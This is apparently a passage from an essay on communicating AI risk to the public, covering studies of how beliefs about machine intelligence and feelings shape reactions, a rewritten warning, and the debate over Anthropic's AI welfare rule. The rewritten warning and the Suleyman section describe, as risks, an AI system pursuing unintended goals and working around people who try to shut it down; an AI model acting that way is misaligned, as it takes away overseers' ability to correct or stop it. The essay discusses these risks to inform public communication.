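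The researchers compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. So the choice of words had at most a small immediate effect.

Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks and severe harms from AI. They came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, though the researchers asked different questions before and after, which could explain part of that result. The evidence was inconclusive on whether even these readers changed their views about loss of control.

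Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to what a text claims than to its style, so writing that a model "knows" something may have little effect on readers. But the result comes from neutral articles, and a verb may matter more when the argument depends on it. Replacing "hates" in "The system hates us" would change the meaning much more than replacing "decides" in "The system decides which film to show".

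### What to expect from each belief

People who assume that a more intelligent AI would be more moral may find a warning about superintelligence reassuring. In the British experiments by Myers and Everett, describing an AI as more intelligent led people to expect better motives from it and usually to trust it more, while the effect on perceived danger varied. A speaker who emphasizes how intelligent future systems will be may therefore raise both trust and alarm. Describing specific abilities, such as writing software or finding security flaws, can make this less likely, because they suggest wisdom less readily than the word "intelligence" does.

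Someone explaining AI risk to the public has to say outright that ability doesn't guarantee good aims. That may not be enough, since some of Myers and Everett's participants still inferred good aims from ability after reading a definition of intelligence that covered harmful goals as well as good ones. An example might work better than an abstract definition.

The requirement belief causes trouble when a warning depends on a machine's emotions. "It will want revenge" invites the reply that machines can't want anything, and a listener who makes that reply may think he has dismissed the risk too. It is unclear how often this happens. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they rejected a statement on extinction risk, few mentioned AI's lack of emotion, and far more said other problems were more important. Avoiding emotional language won't persuade people who reject the warning because they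 are more concerned about another problem, such as climate change.

Telling people that AI feels nothing can lead some of them to think it is harmless, because they take "it has no feelings" to mean "it has no motive". Calling AI a tool may have the same effect. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors Americans use for AI, recommends "tool" over "genie" or "god" because people trust AI more when they see it as warm and humanlike. That is sensible advice for people who believe everything a chatbot tells them. But in Field's survey, the experts who saw future AI as a tool were also the ones who thought they could always turn it off. The metaphor could therefore make people more careful about a chatbot's medical advice but less careful about a system that runs a company's computers.

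People explaining AI risk can often leave out whether AI has feelings. Experiments by Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people see AI as slightly more harmful when it is more independent, and that feelings make no reliable further difference once people know how independent it is. A speaker who says "It can work for days without anyone checking" gives listeners information relevant to the danger, whatever they believe about machine minds. If someone asks about feelings, the speaker can honestly answer that experts disagree about whether a machine could have them, but that it could be dangerous either way.

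### A warning rewritten

The following warning is invented, but films and newspapers have made its logic familiar:

> AI will soon be far smarter than us. It will hate taking orders from its inferiors, and one day it will want us gone.

Ruth believes that intelligence requires feeling and that machines can't feel, so she rejects both sentences. She thinks the machine is neither smart nor capable of hatred, and therefore sees nothing to worry about.

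Omar also thinks that intelligence requires feeling, but he accepts that the machine is intelligent. He may find the warning convincing but draw the wrong lesson from it. If he thinks the problem is resentment, he may conclude that people should treat AI well and be polite to it, and see no need for safety tests.

Ingrid doesn't think that intelligence requires feeling. If she thinks that having goals does, the warning will sound to her like the plot of a film. If she doesn't, she may already be worried, but the talk of hatred will make it seem that the speaker doesn't understand the problem.

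Leo makes the moral inference. He stops at "far smarter than us", because he expects a mind that advanced to be above petty revenge.

The version below is a proposal. It replaces malice with goals, abilities and the limits of training.

> Companies are building AI systems that can plan, write software and operate computers with little supervision. Engineers train these systems by rewarding results that look good. This doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue the goals they intended, especially in situations unlike its training. If it pursues something else, it may work around people who try to shut it down, because a shutdown would keep it from succeeding. It could do this without hating anyone, just as a chess program can trap your king without hating you. Making the system more capable would help it reach its goals but wouldn't automatically improve them.

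The opening sentence describes what the systems do, since many people are unsure what AI is. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which reports on message tests in the United States, noted that the public had a poor grasp of the subject. Before the tests, its researchers ran a pilot survey of how people define AI. The opening sentence also avoids the word "intelligent", so Ruth doesn't have to give up her definition of intelligence before she can consider the danger.

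Omar can learn from the sentences about training where the problem lies and who can work on it. These sentences also draw attention to the people involved. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Johnson and Verdicchio's proposal to treat an AI system as including those people as well as the software. In this case, they include the engineers, who choose what to reward and can choose badly.

The chess program example is meant for Ingrid, who has probably seen one pursue a result without any feeling. If she objects that a chess program's "goal" is only a figure of speech, the speaker can say that training has made the program good at bringing about a certain result. This wording is clumsier but makes no claim about the program's mind. The last sentence is meant for Leo, though evidence from Myers and Everett suggests that he may need a longer explanation.

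The rewrite is more than four times as long as the original, and it lacks a victim, an incident and emotion, any of which might help hold people's attention. A speaker could, as Engagious did, follow it with a real case in which a system got around its restrictions. The rewrite also doesn't say what anyone should do. In an Oxford dissertation based on 1,200 Americans, summarized in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, fear and credibility mattered most for raising perceived risk, but the belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than fear for gaining support for regulation. Adding a sentence about testing systems before release might therefore help.

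No study seems to have tested such a correction. The experiment by Hou and colleagues comes closest, but it reworded neutral articles and didn't measure whether readers thought intelligence required feelings. A proper test would first record people's beliefs, then randomly assign each person one of the two warnings, and afterwards ask how dangerous AI is and why. If the rewrite works, it should help most with people like Ruth and Leo, and fewer readers should answer that machines can't hate.

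The test would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (*d* of 0.2), researchers would need about 390 readers for each version. For a *d* of 0.1, which is closer to the effect of autonomy in the largest of Pauketat's experiments, they would need about 1,570. They would need even more readers to find out whether the rewrite works better on some kinds of people than on others.

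### When companies talk about AI feelings

AI companies also make statements about machine minds, and these reach many more people than any experiment does. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models (*Can AI 'feel' pain?*, Business Standard, October 2026). The rule took effect on November 12 and covers only extreme cases, so users may still get frustrated, write dark fiction or do research.

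Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their treatment matters for their own sake. Given that uncertainty, one can defend the rule as a precaution that hardly affects ordinary users and prevents harm if the models can suffer.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs aren't conscious and don't suffer. He has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" (*Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, TechSpot, December 2026). His reason is that models will become very hard to control if developers tell them in training that their welfare matters.

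Suleyman's argument about control doesn't depend on his view of consciousness. A model that had learned to protect its own welfare might resist a shutdown whether or not it felt anything, much as in the rewritten warning. A defender of Anthropic's rule could reply that it restricts users and doesn't require anyone to train models to value themselves. But models learn from public text, which now includes news about the rule, so it is hard to fully separate restricting users from training models to value themselves.

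Listeners may draw conclusions that neither side intends. Ruth may think that a company worried about cruelty to software has lost touch with reality, and trust its safety warnings less. Omar may take the rule as confirmation that Claude has feelings, and become either kinder to it or more afraid of it. Someone who hears only that AI isn't conscious may feel reassured, although Suleyman was warning about loss of control. Nobody seems to have measured how such statements affect the public's view of danger. Until someone does, a speaker who mentions either position would do well to explain separately what it implies about feelings and about safety.

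### Is it right to tailor a warning?

A speaker who knows what listeners believe can correct their mistakes, for example by telling Leo that ability doesn't guarantee good aims. The speaker can also exploit those mistakes, for example by telling Omar that AI is suffering and will take revenge, because he is inclined to believe it. A useful test is whether listeners would object if they learned why the speaker chose those words.

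Some published advice comes close to failing that test. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so they overestimate the frequency of widely reported tragedies. They then recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Even true stories can leave the public with a false idea of how often such harms happen. A campaigner could fairly reply that rare harms may also justify regulation and that no law passes without public attention, but the campaigner can still say how rare the harm is.

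The researchers who ran the chatbot experiment similarly warned that the same kind of statement could deceive people about what an AI is like, and a company could use one to win unearned trust in its product. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that helps people write stories about how AI might affect their own lives, and argues that people are at less risk of manipulation when they help make a message than when they only read one. It acknowledges that some risk remains, since chatbots can strengthen conspiracy beliefs as well as weaken them.

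A deeper objection is that some worry may be misplaced. Field cites one researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% and another who puts it below 1%. Researchers who count a message as successful whenever it raises worry are assuming that people worry too little. The Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* moved the median estimate to 70%, which left the audience better informed if the true risk is 90% but much worse informed if it is 5%. It would be better to measure whether listeners can explain the argument, say what it assumes, and name a good objection to it.

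Accuracy can also make a message less persuasive. In AI Impacts' first round of polling, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When the group removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. The samples were very small. Campaigners still have reason to include counterarguments, because people usually hear the other side eventually, and those who learn that a speaker hid it may stop listening to that speaker. A listener who becomes less worried after hearing a good objection may also have understood the subject better.

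The rewritten warning isn't neutral either. Its claim that training doesn't guarantee the intended goals is well supported, but it leaves out how likely a serious failure is. A speaker with only a minute could accurately add that experts disagree widely about the odds, which will probably make the warning less frightening.

### Adapting a warning to other countries

Nearly all of these tests took place in the United States or Britain. An exception is *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, which included a Dutch audience and concluded that mass media items can raise awareness of extinction risk. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed people in five Western countries about their concerns but tested their messages only on Americans. They warn that attitudes may differ greatly in poorer parts of the world.

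Asking listeners what they believe about machines is safer than relying on generalizations, such as that East Asians welcome machines with feelings. A speaker can ask "Do you think a machine could want something?" in a few seconds and learn more from the answer than from the listener's nationality. In the study by Ge and colleagues, most Chinese participants wanted an ideal AI to have feelings, and most European Americans didn't. But a speaker who relied on those majorities would have been wrong about nearly a fifth of the Chinese group and a quarter of the European Americans. African Americans were more evenly split, so a guess about them would have been little better than chance.

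Translating a warning about AI requires more care than setting its tone. If a Chewa translator renders "more intelligent" as having more *nzelu*, the sentence may imply that the machine is more responsible, which would contradict the warning. In a language whose everyday word for intelligence includes good conduct, a translator can say instead that the machine "can plan and carry out more difficult tasks". The example of a chess program may also need a local replacement, because it helps only people who have played against one.

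The claims about goals, training and control should stay the same in every country, because the risks they describe don't depend on where the reader lives. A translator can check whether the translation conveys them by asking a few local readers to retell the warning in their own words. If the readers say that the machine is angry, or that it will be wise enough to behave well, the translation needs more work.
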